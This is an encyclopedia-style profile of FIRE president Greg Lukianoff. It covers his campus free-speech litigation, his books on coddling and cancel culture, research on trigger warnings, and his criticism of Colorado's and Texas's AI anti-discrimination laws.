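# Greg Lukianoff's career in free-speech law, his books and his work on artificial intelligence

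## From Stanford Law School to the head of FIRE

Greg Lukianoff (born 1974) is an American lawyer and author who leads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech nonprofit based in Philadelphia. He joined the organization in 2001, when it was two years old and dealt only with universities, and he has run it since 2006. He has written or co-written several books, the best known being *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018). In 2024 he testified before Congress about artificial intelligence, and FIRE now works on AI law as well.

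### Education and posts

Lukianoff earned his undergraduate degree at American University and then a law degree from Stanford in 2000. At Stanford he concentrated on constitutional law and the First Amendment, which bars the US government from abridging freedom of speech. His early jobs included work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California and for a refugee aid organization in Prague (FIRE, 2005). He was practicing law in northern California when FIRE hired him as its first director of legal and public advocacy. FIRE relied on both legal argument and publicity in its dealings with universities.

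Lukianoff became president of FIRE because his predecessor, David French, left. In *A Personal Message from FIRE President David French*, French told supporters in 2005 that he was returning to legal practice in Tennessee and had taken steps to enlist in the Army Reserve as a military lawyer. FIRE then had 12 full-time staff and received a record 60 complaints that October. The board made Lukianoff interim president from January 1, 2006. On March 23, after a national search, FIRE (2006) announced that he would keep the job.

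He later became chief executive officer too, probably before 2018: an undated biography, Cato Unbound's *Greg Lukianoff*, gives him both titles and lists his 2014 book but not the one from 2018. He still holds both, and FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff*, the organization's own profile, introduces him as president and CEO. (The "executive director" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *From 'cancel culture' watchdog to Trump antagonist* (2026) is a slip.)

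### How a campus case runs

The civil libertarians Alan Charles Kors and Harvey Silverglate founded FIRE in 1999. Kors was a historian at the University of Pennsylvania, and Silverglate was a lawyer who had served on the board of the ACLU of Massachusetts. The year before, they had published *The Shadow University*, a polemic against campus censorship. The book grew out of a 1993 case at Kors's university, which had charged a student with racial harassment for shouting "water buffalo" at a group of Black women outside his dormitory. Kors and Silverglate objected to speech codes, university rules that punish or restrict expression the First Amendment would protect from government. They set up FIRE to defend individual students and professors who got into trouble under such rules.

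A case usually starts with a complaint. FIRE hears from about 1,500 people a year and helps roughly 400 of them. Its staff also search the news and social media for violations. Legal director Will Creeley told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they are partly looking for "cases you can tell a story with." FIRE then writes to the university, setting out the constitutional problem or, if the college is private, the promises of free expression it has made to its students. If the administration does not give way, FIRE takes the story to the press.

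For more than a decade FIRE did no more than that. Lawsuits were slow and expensive, and Creeley described the aim as making violations so painful for a school that it would stop committing them. In 2014 FIRE began to sue. Its first four cases included one against a California college that confined protest to a "free speech zone" and one for students at Iowa State University, where administrators had told them not to use the university's name on T-shirts for a marijuana-reform group. FIRE won all four. Its letters have carried more weight since then because a lawsuit can follow.

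One of the cases that Lukianoff oversaw as interim president shows how these disputes tend to depend on the label a university gives to speech. William Paterson University, a public institution in New Jersey, punished a Muslim student for "harassment" after he gave his religious opinion of homosexuality in an e-mail reply to a professor. A public university may punish harassment but not an opinion, however offensive, so the punishment depended on that label. The Supreme Court's test for harassment between students requires conduct that is severe, pervasive and objectively offensive, and a single reply to a professor is nowhere near that. FIRE challenged the label and won.

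FIRE fought a similar accusation in 2008. Indiana University-Purdue University Indianapolis had accused a student, who worked as a janitor, of racial harassment after a coworker saw him reading a history of the Ku Klux Klan's defeat at Notre Dame. The book's cover showed robed Klansmen and burning crosses. The university eventually apologized.

Hampton University was a harder case because it is private, so the Constitution does not apply. It had threatened to expel several students for handing out unapproved flyers against the Bush administration's response to Hurricane Katrina. After FIRE protested, Hampton gave the students a minor punishment and issued a public statement in favor of free expression, a partial win that is about what publicity can achieve in such cases.

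### The First Amendment ideas behind the work

The First Amendment limits only the government, so it applies to William Paterson, a public university, but not to Hampton, a private one. The government includes public universities, police officers and also courts, because a judge who orders someone to pay damages for speaking is using state power. A private college, employer or publisher is not bound by the First Amendment and may refuse to carry the speech of people whose views it dislikes, or stop employing them.

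Government may regulate speech to some extent, and how strictly a court reviews a rule depends on what triggers the rule. A ban on loudspeakers after midnight applies regardless of the message, but a ban on using loudspeakers to criticize the mayor is a content-based restriction because it applies only to a particular message. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based restrictions, which means the government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, so that no less restrictive rule would do. Few rules survive this test. A few categories of speech, including true threats, defamation and fraud, have little or no protection, so anyone who wants to punish speech has a reason to claim that it belongs to one of them. William Paterson did much the same with "harassment."

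The First Amendment also protects people from compelled speech, which is when the government forces them to speak. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. FIRE applies this principle to "diversity statements," in which universities require job applicants or professors to describe their commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. In 2023 it sued the California Community Colleges system, arguing that the system forced professors to promote contested political ideas. Courts are more lenient when a law makes a business disclose plain, undisputed facts about what it sells, so disputes over mandatory labels or notices are often about whether the wording is fact or opinion.

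Jawboning, finally, is informal pressure by officials on a private company to suppress or change speech. An official who cannot lawfully ban a post may instead pressure the company that hosts it. Officials may legally persuade a company but not coerce it, and the line is hard to find because a regulator seldom needs to spell out a threat. FIRE has opposed the practice under presidents of both parties. In one such dispute, according to FIRE's *VICTORY* release, the federal government agreed in 2026 to permanently stop censoring a Facebook group and an app that two Midwesterners had created to report on public activity by immigration agents. Officials had a way to apply pressure because both the group and the app depended on private companies to reach an audience.

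### Beyond the campus

In June 2022 FIRE changed the E in its name from "Education" to "Expression" and announced a three-year, $75 million expansion into litigation, research and public education for American society at large. The plan put FIRE in competition with the ACLU, long the country's leading defender of free speech. Cato Institute's *ACLU just got some much needed free speech competition* pointed out at the time that most free-speech disputes outside universities concern a museum that drops an exhibition or a publisher that drops an author, which these institutions have a legal right to do. FIRE can argue that they should tolerate more speech, but it cannot sue them under the First Amendment for refusing.

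Donations to FIRE rose from $7.2 million in 2015 to $36.5 million in 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by February 2026 FIRE had a budget of $32 million, about 130 staff and some 12,000 members who each paid $25 a year.

Much of FIRE's best-known recent litigation is against Donald Trump or his administration. Shortly before the 2024 election, the pollster J. Ann Selzer published a poll in the *Des Moines Register* that had Kamala Harris ahead by 3 points in Iowa, which Trump won by 13. Trump and two Iowa Republicans sued Selzer, her company, the newspaper and its owner for consumer fraud (Belin, 2026, *Why Trump's lawsuit against Selzer, Des Moines Register failed on every level*). FIRE defended Selzer. The First Amendment applied even though Trump sued as a private citizen, because it limits courts' power to penalize political speech. Judge Scott Beattie dismissed the case on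 September 23, 2026. He wrote that the plaintiffs wanted to stretch Iowa law until the most strongly protected kind of speech became "a liability," as quoted in FIRE's *VICTORY* release of the same day. Trump's team intends to take the case to the Iowa Supreme Court, according to CBS News' *Iowa judge dismisses Trump's lawsuit against pollster Ann Selzer over 2024 poll*.

The other case concerns two provisions of immigration law that allow the secretary of state to make a noncitizen deportable on foreign-policy grounds and to revoke a visa at any time. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used them against people who had spoken up for the Palestinian cause. Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, spent 45 days in detention after co-writing a student-newspaper op-ed that urged Tufts to divest from Israel.

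FIRE sued Rubio in August 2025 on behalf of plaintiffs including the *Stanford Daily*, Stanford's student newspaper. The paper complained that fear of deportation had silenced some international students, according to CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules*. On August 28, 2026, a federal court held that both provisions violate the First Amendment. In announcing the decision, FIRE said the court was the first in the country to rule directly on the question. The government appealed, so neither victory is final yet. Law360's *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal* reports that the appeals court agreed to hear the case quickly.

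### The dispute over FIRE's part in political pressure on universities

Despite these cases, some people still suspect that FIRE belongs to the political right. Its donors include the Bradley Foundation, the Sarah Scaife Foundation and the Charles Koch Institute, which mostly support conservative and libertarian causes. In a discussion that Tonkovich (2022) opened on Academe Blog, a forum of the American Association of University Professors, one complaint is that a conservative professor founded FIRE in reaction to student protest, and that it defends the expression of opinion rather than scholarship. Assigned Media's *Can a Group Allied With the Right Defend the 1st Amendment for All?* bases its criticism on a lawsuit over an Ohio school district's pronoun policy. FIRE joined the conservative Manhattan Institute in an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party) that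 called the policy compelled speech. The critic replies that the district had never imposed an absolute requirement to use anyone's preferred pronouns.

FIRE's other donors include the center-left Knight Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies. But funders are weak evidence of its politics either way, and the people it defends are better evidence. Of the six successes it credited to Lukianoff in March 2006, three involved religious believers or conservatives and one involved the students at Hampton who were protesting against a Republican president. Its early casework did tilt toward conservatives, though a neutral organization would probably have had a tilt too at universities where progressives dominated. That tilt has since reversed, and by 2024, 60 percent of its casework concerned people who faced censorship from their political right.

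A more serious charge is that FIRE helped prepare the government's present campaign against universities. In 2015 Lukianoff himself filmed a Yale student screaming at a professor during a dispute over Halloween costumes, and the video made national news. Since 2020 FIRE has published yearly free-speech rankings of colleges, in which Harvard has repeatedly come at or near the bottom. State legislatures and the Trump administration have cited the rankings to justify punishing universities.

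Bradford Vivian, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that FIRE's databases were "totally subjective, arbitrary, politically motivated tools" and that others could easily misuse its misinformation. Charles Walker, a retired attorney, objected that the rankings measure things like shaming between individuals, which First Amendment law does not address.

Lukianoff rejected the blame in *The worst of both worlds for campus free speech* (2025), an essay published in The Dispatch on December 30. He answered the question of whether he felt guilty for contributing to the backlash: "No, because I did no such thing." He argued that FIRE had documented censorship and warned that it would provoke a reaction, and that the guilt belonged to the administrators, faculty and students who had let censorship become normal. He also wrote that government was now the leading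 force behind attempts to punish campus speech, and that it could threaten funding and immigration status in ways no dean could.

He supported that claim with FIRE's own counts. Its database of attempts to punish scholars has 114 entries for 2025 in which politicians were among the sources of the campaign, compared with 102 from 2000 through 2024. The database has 525 entries in total for 2025, almost three-fifths of them from a single episode at the US Naval Academy. If that episode is counted once, the total is 216, still above the previous record of 203. The episode does not explain the increase in entries involving politicians, because its around 300 entries cannot all be among the 114.

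In FIRE's separate database on students, cases involving politicians or officials rose from single digits in 2024 to about a third of the total. Representative Derrick Van Orden, for example, announced a bill to strip Oberlin College of federal funds unless it expelled a student over her social media posts. FIRE noted that one of the posts called for the return of political assassinations.

FIRE compiles these figures itself, and they count attempts at punishment, many of which may have failed. Even so, the rise from about four entries a year to 114 is too large for loose definitions alone to explain. The figures support Lukianoff's view of where the pressure now comes from, but they cannot show whether FIRE's work helped cause it. Nobody disputes that politicians have used the rankings, but people disagree about whether the rankings were sound and whether those who publish a criticism are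 responsible for what the powerful do with it. Creeley called it "galling" to see FIRE's work invoked for a crackdown and promised to fight anyone who misused it. When the administration tried to cut off Harvard's federal funding, FIRE filed a brief on Harvard's side.

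## The books on campus speech, fragility and cancel culture

Lukianoff's three main books are about how people react to speech they dislike. He wrote *Unlearning Liberty* (2012) alone, *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018) with the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, and *The Canceling of the American Mind* (2023) with the journalist Rikki Schlott. Encounter Books published his *Freedom from Speech* in 2014. He and Nadine Strossen, president of the ACLU from 1991 to 2008, wrote *The War on Words* (2025), a reply to ten common arguments against free speech.

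### Unlearning Liberty

*Unlearning Liberty* came out in hardcover on October 23, 2012, and in paperback in March 2014, which is why some lists give the later year. Lukianoff argues that a generation of censorship at universities has taught students the wrong lessons about living in a free society, and that they take those lessons with them when they leave. In FIRE's announcement (2012), he said that repression on campus "impedes and distorts the way we talk to each other as Americans."

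He explained how this might happen in a 2023 podcast interview with Lex Fridman. People who expect punishment for an opinion stop sharing it with anyone who might get them into trouble. They end up talking mostly to people who already agree with them, and groups like that tend to become more extreme.

The book opens with the case of Hayden Barnes, a student at Valdosta State University in Georgia. In 2007 the university's president, Ronald Zaccari, planned to build two parking garages. Barnes objected and posted a collage on Facebook that included the words "Zaccari Memorial Parking Garage," a joke about Zaccari's claim that the project would be part of his legacy. Zaccari took "memorial" as a threat to his life, and the university expelled Barnes. The legal dispute lasted eight years.

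The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Unlearning Liberty* noted that Lukianoff complains more than once of "PC run amok" but takes care to include cases that appeal to both left and right. They include those of a Georgia art professor censored for parodying the Confederate flag and a Pennsylvania student whose college stopped them from advocating gun rights.

Cases like these are good evidence that universities punish lawful speech, but weak evidence for the other half of the thesis, that this damages debate outside universities. Many other things could have made political argument in the United States worse, so testing that claim would require, for example, comparing graduates of restrictive and permissive universities.

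### The Coddling of the American Mind

For most of Lukianoff's career, administrators asked for censorship and students opposed them. In the fall of 2013 he began to hear about students who wanted professors to remove "triggering" material from courses. According to *The Coddling*'s introduction, he was struck that the students gave health as their reason. They argued that a speech or a book would injure somebody, whereas earlier protesters had tried to keep out speakers whose ideas they thought evil.

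Lukianoff had treated his own depression with cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), and he thought he recognized the reasoning. CBT rests on the finding that depressed and anxious people tend to make certain errors of thought, called cognitive distortions. One is catastrophizing, as when a student fails a quiz and concludes that he will never get a job. The patient learns the names of about a dozen distortions. Each time he notices one, he names it, describes the facts, considers other interpretations and picks the one that fits the facts best. His feelings tend to change to match, and with practice the process becomes automatic.

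In May 2014 Lukianoff took Haidt to lunch to discuss his theory that students were picking up the habits that cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) tries to remove. *The Coddling of the American Mind* (Lukianoff and Haidt, 2015), an essay for The Atlantic, examined campus disputes one cognitive distortion at a time. They thought that people who treat their own offense as proof of a speaker's wrongdoing are engaged in "emotional reasoning." Their example of catastrophizing was the case of an accounting instructor at the University of Central Florida who saw pained faces in a review session and joked about being on a "killing spree." One student reported him. Nearly 20 others wrote to say that he had obviously been joking, but the university suspended him and demanded that a mental-health professional certify that he was not a threat.

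The essay's best-known target was the trigger warning, a notice that course material might cause a strong emotional response. Lukianoff and Haidt based their argument on exposure therapy. A woman who fears elevators will keep the fear if she avoids them, but she gets better by approaching them in small steps, first looking at one from across a lobby and eventually riding up one floor. A classroom is a good place for this practice because a discussion of violence is unlikely to lead to actual violence. They also worried that the much larger number of students with no trauma might learn from the warnings that books are dangerous. They wanted universities to discourage warnings without forbidding them, and to teach CBT to new students.

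The essay became one of the five most-viewed articles in The Atlantic's history, and Lukianoff and his co-author expanded it into the 2018 book. In it, they argue against three "Great Untruths," which they define as ideas that contradict ancient wisdom and modern psychological research on well-being, and that harm whoever adopts them.

The Untruth of Fragility is "What doesn't kill you makes you weaker." Lukianoff and Haidt apply the exposure argument to a whole education. They think people grow more capable by dealing with difficulty, so students who avoid upsetting ideas lose the chance to practice. In time those students become less able to cope, and the belief comes true.

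"Always trust your feelings," the Untruth of Emotional Reasoning, is close to the opposite of what a CBT patient learns.

The Untruth of Us Versus Them is "Life is a battle between good people and evil people." The relevant cognitive distortions are all-or-nothing thinking and labeling, in which people judge someone's whole character by a single bad remark. The rest of the argument, from Haidt's field of moral psychology, is that people partly show loyalty to a team when they make moral judgments, and risk looking like traitors if they admit that the other side has a point.

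One of the book's examples comes from Columbia University, where undergraduates must take a course on Western literature. In 2015 four students wrote in the campus newspaper that students "need to feel safe in the classroom" and that many of the texts contained offensive and triggering material. Lukianoff and Haidt agree that the students made some important points about the reading list. But they object to judging literature as safe or dangerous, because readers who expect danger may feel threatened by a book they would otherwise have found merely unpleasant.

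### The proposed causes

Lukianoff and Haidt trace the change to six causes. Two are rising anxiety and depression among teenagers and growing political polarization, both of which they connect with smartphones and social media. Two more are fearful parenting and the decline of free play, which the psychologist Peter Gray defines as activity that the participants choose and direct themselves. The last two are the growth of a university bureaucracy meant to protect students and a growing passion for social justice on campus.

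The timing fits some of these trends better than others. Facebook opened to 13-year-olds in 2006, so the first students to have used it throughout their teens reached college in 2011, shortly before Lukianoff noticed the change. Unsupervised childhood became less common in the 1980s, and *The Decline of Play*, a chapter of the book, reports that the best kinds of play have been in decline since the 1970s. A slow trend like that cannot by itself explain a sudden change around 2013. It may have made students more vulnerable to something else, but the six trends affected much the same people in overlapping years, and the book offers no way to measure how much each contributed.

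Lukianoff has conceded part of this. In a later series of updates, "Catching Up With Coddling," he labeled two points as caveats, the first about social media. In a conversation with the journalist Kate Julian, published by FIRE, he accepted that the smartphone explanation has limits, since it is hard to see how phones would affect children too young to own one. He still thought phones were part of the cause.

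A response in Commonweal placed the 2015 essay in a familiar genre that uses anecdotes to suggest enforced conformity. Michael Roth, the president of Wesleyan University, doubted in The Washington Post that students had lost power because somebody had convinced them they were fragile. Moira Weigel wrote in The Guardian that the authors, who were free from discrimination themselves, treated as imaginary the crises that moved young people to act.

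The book contains an answer to Weigel's criticism. Lukianoff and Haidt write that they do not regard students' claims about injustice as usually distorted, only that students now tend to think about real problems in ways that make them seem more threatening and harder to solve. That is a reasonable position, but someone has to decide which reactions are out of proportion, and in the book Lukianoff and Haidt do so case by case, using stories they selected. This makes the experimental research important.

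### Research on trigger warnings and distorted thinking

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (2023), the psychologists Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined the results of 12 studies, the oldest from 2018. In these studies, participants saw a warning before an upsetting text, image or video, and researchers measured responses such as anxiety, heart rate and whether participants chose to look. Most studies included trauma survivors, the people the warnings are supposed to help. Only two of the 144 separate results came from samples without any survivors, according to the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023).

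The table gives the main results. The effect sizes are from a 2022 preprint, as summarized in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings*, and the numbers of studies are from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. An effect size of 1 means the groups with and without a warning differed by one standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

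| Outcome | Studies | Effect size | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | -0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | -0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | -0.02 to 0.14 |

So a warning makes people more anxious before they see the material and makes almost no difference once they see it. But in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, a survey in Germany, 83 percent of students wanted a warning before upsetting material, and many believed it would make their reaction milder.

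Lukianoff and Haidt were therefore right that trigger warnings do little for the people they are meant to help. Their claim that warnings do harm has less support. Participants who received a warning were no more likely to avoid the material, and in some experiments they were more likely to choose it. Lukianoff and Haidt worried more that years of warnings would teach students to see ideas as dangerous. Most of the experiments tested people only once, so they could not detect an effect that builds up slowly.

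One experiment found a benefit to safe spaces, which the book also criticizes. Flinders University's *Trigger warnings fall flat, but safe spaces build trust in the classroom* (2025) describes an experiment in which 738 US students watched a short lecture related to trauma. The instructor introduced it with a trigger warning, a statement that the class was a safe space, both or neither. The safe-space message made students more comfortable and more trusting of the instructor, but the trigger warning did not. Only a much longer study could show whether such students also become less resilient. PsyPost's *Professors who use safe space language seen as more caring* describes research on the same kinds of messages, in which liberals and conservatives reacted alike. Students' reactions depended more on whether they believed that words cause lasting harm.

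Jared Celniker and three colleagues tested whether distorted thinking was linked to beliefs about safety. Sanchez (2022) described their online survey of 786 students at the University of California, Irvine, in *Cognitive distortions linked to safetyism beliefs, support for trigger warnings*. The students rated how often they engaged in ten cognitive distortions and how strongly they agreed with statements such as the claim that emotional discomfort is dangerous. Those who reported more distortions were more likely to hold these beliefs, to think that words can harm and to support trigger warnings. The association with the safety beliefs remained after the researchers allowed for resilience and analytical thinking.

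Lukianoff and Haidt apparently wrote a comment, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Trigger Warnings*, welcoming the result as consistent with their claim that the Great Untruths harm people who accept them. But the distress may come first, leading anxious students to want more protection and so to adopt the beliefs. Celniker and his colleagues cautioned that a third factor could produce both, that distorted thinking might go with extreme beliefs of any kind, and that their scale for safety beliefs was new. A single survey also cannot show that universities teach distorted thinking, because researchers would have to follow students from before they arrive until they graduate.

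A survey of nearly 1,000 American adults suggests that the pattern may not be limited to campuses. People who believed more strongly that words do lasting harm were more likely to struggle with depression and to want controversial views suppressed, according to *Belief that words cause lasting harm is tied to politics*, an article in The College Fix, a conservative student-news site.

### The Canceling of the American Mind

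By 2023 Lukianoff had moved from the reasons people give for censorship to the campaigns to punish speech. He and Schlott define cancel culture as the increase, since about 2014, in campaigns to have people fired, expelled, kept off platforms or otherwise punished for speech that the First Amendment protects or would protect, and the climate of conformity that follows. The words "would protect" extend the definition to private employers and colleges. The definition leaves out people punished for something other than speech. The Daily Beast's *Don't stop using the term cancel culture* gives the example of Andrew Cuomo, the former governor of New York, who blamed cancel culture for the accusations of sexual harassment that led him to resign.

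Lukianoff and Schlott see cancellation as a way to win an argument without answering it, and they describe milder tactics that also avoid the question of whether what the speaker said is true. The left's "Perfect Rhetorical Fortress" is a series of questions about a speaker's politics, race, sex and so on, any of which can be a reason to stop listening. The right's "Efficient Rhetorical Fortress" is a shorter set of rules that allows people to ignore liberals, experts and journalists and, among Trump's firmest supporters, anyone who opposes him. Lukianoff and Schlott add a fourth Great Untruth, "Bad people only have bad opinions," to explain the appeal of such tactics.

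One of their cases is Yoel Inbar, a psychologist who was a candidate for a job at the University of California, Los Angeles. Students objected because he had criticized diversity statements as compelled speech and empty "value signaling," and the university turned him down (Jacobs, 2023).

The book's claim about scale is more controversial. In *The new Red Scare taking over America's college campuses* (2023), an op-ed for the Washington Examiner, Lukianoff counted more than 1,000 campaigns to punish professors in nine and a half years. About two-thirds succeeded, and almost 200 professors lost their jobs. He compared this with the roughly 100 professors whom universities fired for real or imagined communist sympathies between 1947 and 1957, and concluded that the present was worse on several measures.

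*Scholars Under Fire* (2023), which Komi Frey and Sean Stevens wrote for FIRE, explains the method behind such counts. They looked for cases mainly in campus, local and national news, then checked nine lists, some by individual scholars and some by conservative outlets. For each case they recorded what the scholar had said, who wanted punishment, whether the pressure came from the scholar's left or right, and the outcome. They found 1,080 attempts to punish scholars from 2000 through 2022, including 4 in 2000 and 145 in 2022. Of these, 698 led to a sanction, which could be just an investigation, and 225 led to a "termination."

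The database's terminations include contracts that universities did not renew and people they did not hire, so a case like Inbar's counts even though he never had the job. For the McCarthy era, FIRE estimates that universities fired 100 to 150 professors or forced them to resign. From 2014 through 2022 the database has 156 terminations, 44 of them of tenured professors. The two totals are about the same, but the modern one would probably be lower without the broader definition.

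Universities also employed far fewer professors in the 1950s, so the chance of losing a job over politics was almost certainly higher then. FIRE puts the number of instructional staff now at about 1.39 million, which makes 145 attempts in 2022 roughly one for every 9,600 teachers.

Lukianoff's best answer is that most cases never become public. In his op-ed he cites surveys in which about one professor in six said they had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over speech. He also points out that before 1957 it was unclear whether a university could fire someone for radical politics, but for 50 years the courts have clearly forbidden public universities to do so.

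A few punishments can also frighten many people. As evidence, Lukianoff cites the share of professors who censored themselves, which was 9 percent in the 1950s and almost 90 percent in 2023. But these figures depend heavily on what the survey asks. When FIRE surveyed professors in 2022, 25 percent said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications, and 45 percent said the same about meetings and other contact with administrators, colleagues or student groups. FIRE's definition of self-censorship included holding back for fear of exclusion from social events. The evidence suggests that professors are warier than they were in 1955, but far less than ten times as wary.

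The rise since 2014 is probably real, but reliance on news reports may exaggerate it. Once cancel culture became a national subject, journalists and activists began to record cases that might have gone unnoticed in 2003. FIRE also included in its count of attempts 61 pages from 2021 on which the conservative group Turning Point USA urged people to contact a professor's university. These pages made up more than a quarter of that year's entries, and none led to a sanction.

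Those entries are relevant to another criticism, that Lukianoff pays too little attention to pressure from the right. His op-ed mentions the scarcity of conservative professors and gives no figures on who starts the campaigns. FIRE's data are more balanced than the op-ed suggests. Overall, 52 percent of attempts came from the scholar's left and 41 percent from the right, but more came from the right in both 2021 and 2022. Most attempts by undergraduates and fellow scholars came from the left, while more than four-fifths of those by government officials came from the right.

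The book does cover both sides. *How to cancel cancel culture or not* credits it with showing pervasive efforts by left and right to shut down speech, but finds its analysis "at times incomplete, misleading, and marked by questionable generalizations." The right's part has since become harder to overlook. When the comedian Jimmy Kimmel was taken off the air in September 2025, Dave Portnoy, a Trump supporter and the founder of Barstool Sports, denied that it was cancel culture and called it "consequences for your actions." Banished's *What We Keep Getting Wrong about the Cancel Culture Debate* points out that progressives had defended earlier cancellations in almost the same words. Lukianoff had devoted one installment of his updates to *Coddling* to censorship from the right, and he returned to the subject in his December 2025 essay for The Dispatch.

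## His case against state laws on AI discrimination

In February 2024, Lukianoff testified about AI before the House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. In his written statement, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, he treated AI mainly as a tool for creating knowledge. He described knowledge as the result of endless testing by many people, who gradually remove falsehoods and get closer to the truth. The printing press and the internet had helped by making information easier to share, and he thought AI could help even more.

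Lukianoff feared that a "regulatory panic" would let a few people decide which ideas and even which questions to permit, "in the name of 'safety' or 'alignment.'" Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. He had seen universities stretch harassment rules far enough to punish people for reading, and he expected officials to stretch "safety" and "alignment" too.

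He also feared regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain influence over the regulator or benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A handful of companies would then supply most of the answers people get from AI. Lukianoff believed that existing models often shared the political biases of the expert class, and that without competing models the public could not trust AI's factual claims. He proposed decentralized development, with many developers building AI independently. He named no AI bill in the statement, but his later essays focus on laws against algorithmic discrimination.

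### From negligence to censorship

Colorado passed the first broad law of this kind in May 2024. The Colorado AI Act required companies that build AI systems ("developers") and businesses that use them ("deployers") to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The term covers unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disfavor people because of race, sex, age or another protected trait, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024). The duty applied to AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision." The Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024) lists eight areas for such decisions, including employment, housing, insurance and lending.

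In spring 2025 Lukianoff criticized the Act and similar bills in other states in an essay with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the AI policy writer Dean Ball. *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, published by R Street, begins with an imaginary bigot who discriminates against a couple because of their race. The authorities find out which library books influenced him, then fine the library and the publisher. Lukianoff and his co-authors think a state does much the same when it holds an AI developer responsible for what someone else does with a model's output.

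They then explain how such a law would lead to censorship. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent without meaning any harm. A developer that could be held liable for negligence has a reason to make its model avoid any output that might later look discriminatory. Since people increasingly use the same general models to learn about the world, this caution would affect much more than hiring or lending. The bias could also change with the party in power.

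Lukianoff and his co-authors predict that requiring impact assessments, which are written reviews of the risks in each covered use of AI, would lead managers to centralize decisions about AI to limit the paperwork. Committees would review each proposal, and companies would keep bad plans because a change might require a new assessment. Some would monitor their employees for unapproved uses of AI. The essay cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy than from inventing it.

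They also consider the laws unnecessary. In April 2023 four federal agencies declared that existing legal authority applied to automated systems as it did to other practices, and a year later they repeated this declaration with five more agencies. States have their own laws against discrimination and deceptive business practices. Lukianoff and his co-authors would apply these existing laws when discrimination occurs, and accept state action against deepfakes and fraud.

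### The Texas law and the comparison with China

Lukianoff next criticized the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA). Its first version relied on negligence, like Colorado's Act, but the version that became law in June 2025 prohibits intentional discrimination. It also prohibits AI intended to "infringe, restrict, or impair" a constitutional right.

In *Don't Teach the Robots to Lie* (2025), Lukianoff and his FIRE colleague Adam Goldstein wrote that the Texas law's requirement of intent set it "slightly apart" from Colorado's. But they argued that under either law developers would have to anticipate every conceivable unequal result and train their models to avoid uncomfortable truths. They compared the likely effect to conditions at Harvard, where, by their account, colleagues had ostracized the economist Roland Fryer over his research on police shootings.

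This describes the Texas law poorly. Under that law, a developer that does not intend to discriminate has little reason to search for every accidental disparity, so the argument about negligence mostly fails. The worry still has some basis, because an attorney general might infer intent if a company discovers a disparity and does nothing about it. An investigation can also be expensive for a company that did nothing wrong. But these objections concern how a state might enforce the law, and they are weaker than the claim that the law requires models to lie.

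In April 2026 Lukianoff and Thierer discussed the comparison with China in the R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, a response to an op-ed by Cameron Berg, the founder of an AI research nonprofit. Berg had argued that advanced AI tends to undermine governments that depend on censorship. Lukianoff and Thierer added that training a model to avoid forbidden subjects makes it less trustworthy on other subjects. They feared that American states would cause a milder version of the same problem by rewarding cautious answers.

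As evidence of the American advantage, Lukianoff and Thierer cited private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But free speech is only one of many differences between the two countries, and these figures leave out Chinese state spending. The essay is more persuasive when it addresses conservatives. Lukianoff and Thierer agree that many models have elite biases, but they oppose a "right-coded censorship machine" as a response and want rival models to compete instead.

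### A bank that uses AI to decide loans

Suppose a bank buys an AI model that scores loan applicants. The model gives lower scores to people who have moved often, so the bank turns down more Black applicants than white applicants who are equally likely to repay. Neither the bank nor the developer intended this.

The table compares the Colorado AI Act as passed in 2024, TRAIGA as enacted, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The Colorado duties come partly from summaries by the Colorado General Assembly (2024) and the New Mexico Legislature, and the state penalties come from Lukianoff and Goldstein's article.

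| | Colorado AI Act | TRAIGA | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable care against unlawful treatment or impact | No intentional discrimination | No discrimination against credit applicants |
| Developer's main duties | Take reasonable care and report known or foreseeable discrimination risks to the state and to deployers | Do not build AI intended to discriminate | Usually none, since the law binds lenders |
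| Bank's main duties | Run a risk program, assess the system every year, notify applicants and report discrimination within 90 days | Do not use AI with intent to discriminate | Treat applicants lawfully and give specific reasons for a refusal |
| Who can enforce it | State attorney general | State attorney general | Federal agencies and applicants |
| Maximum state penalty | $20,000 per violation | $200,000, or $40,000 a day for a continuing violation | Not applicable |

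Under the Colorado Act, the bank's annual assessment should have revealed the disparity. If the disparity was unlawful and the bank had never looked for it, the attorney general could have acted. A bank that had followed the required steps would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. In Texas, the bank would probably not have violated TRAIGA. Both state laws can also excuse a bank that already complies with banking regulation, so a non-bank lender would face more legal risk.

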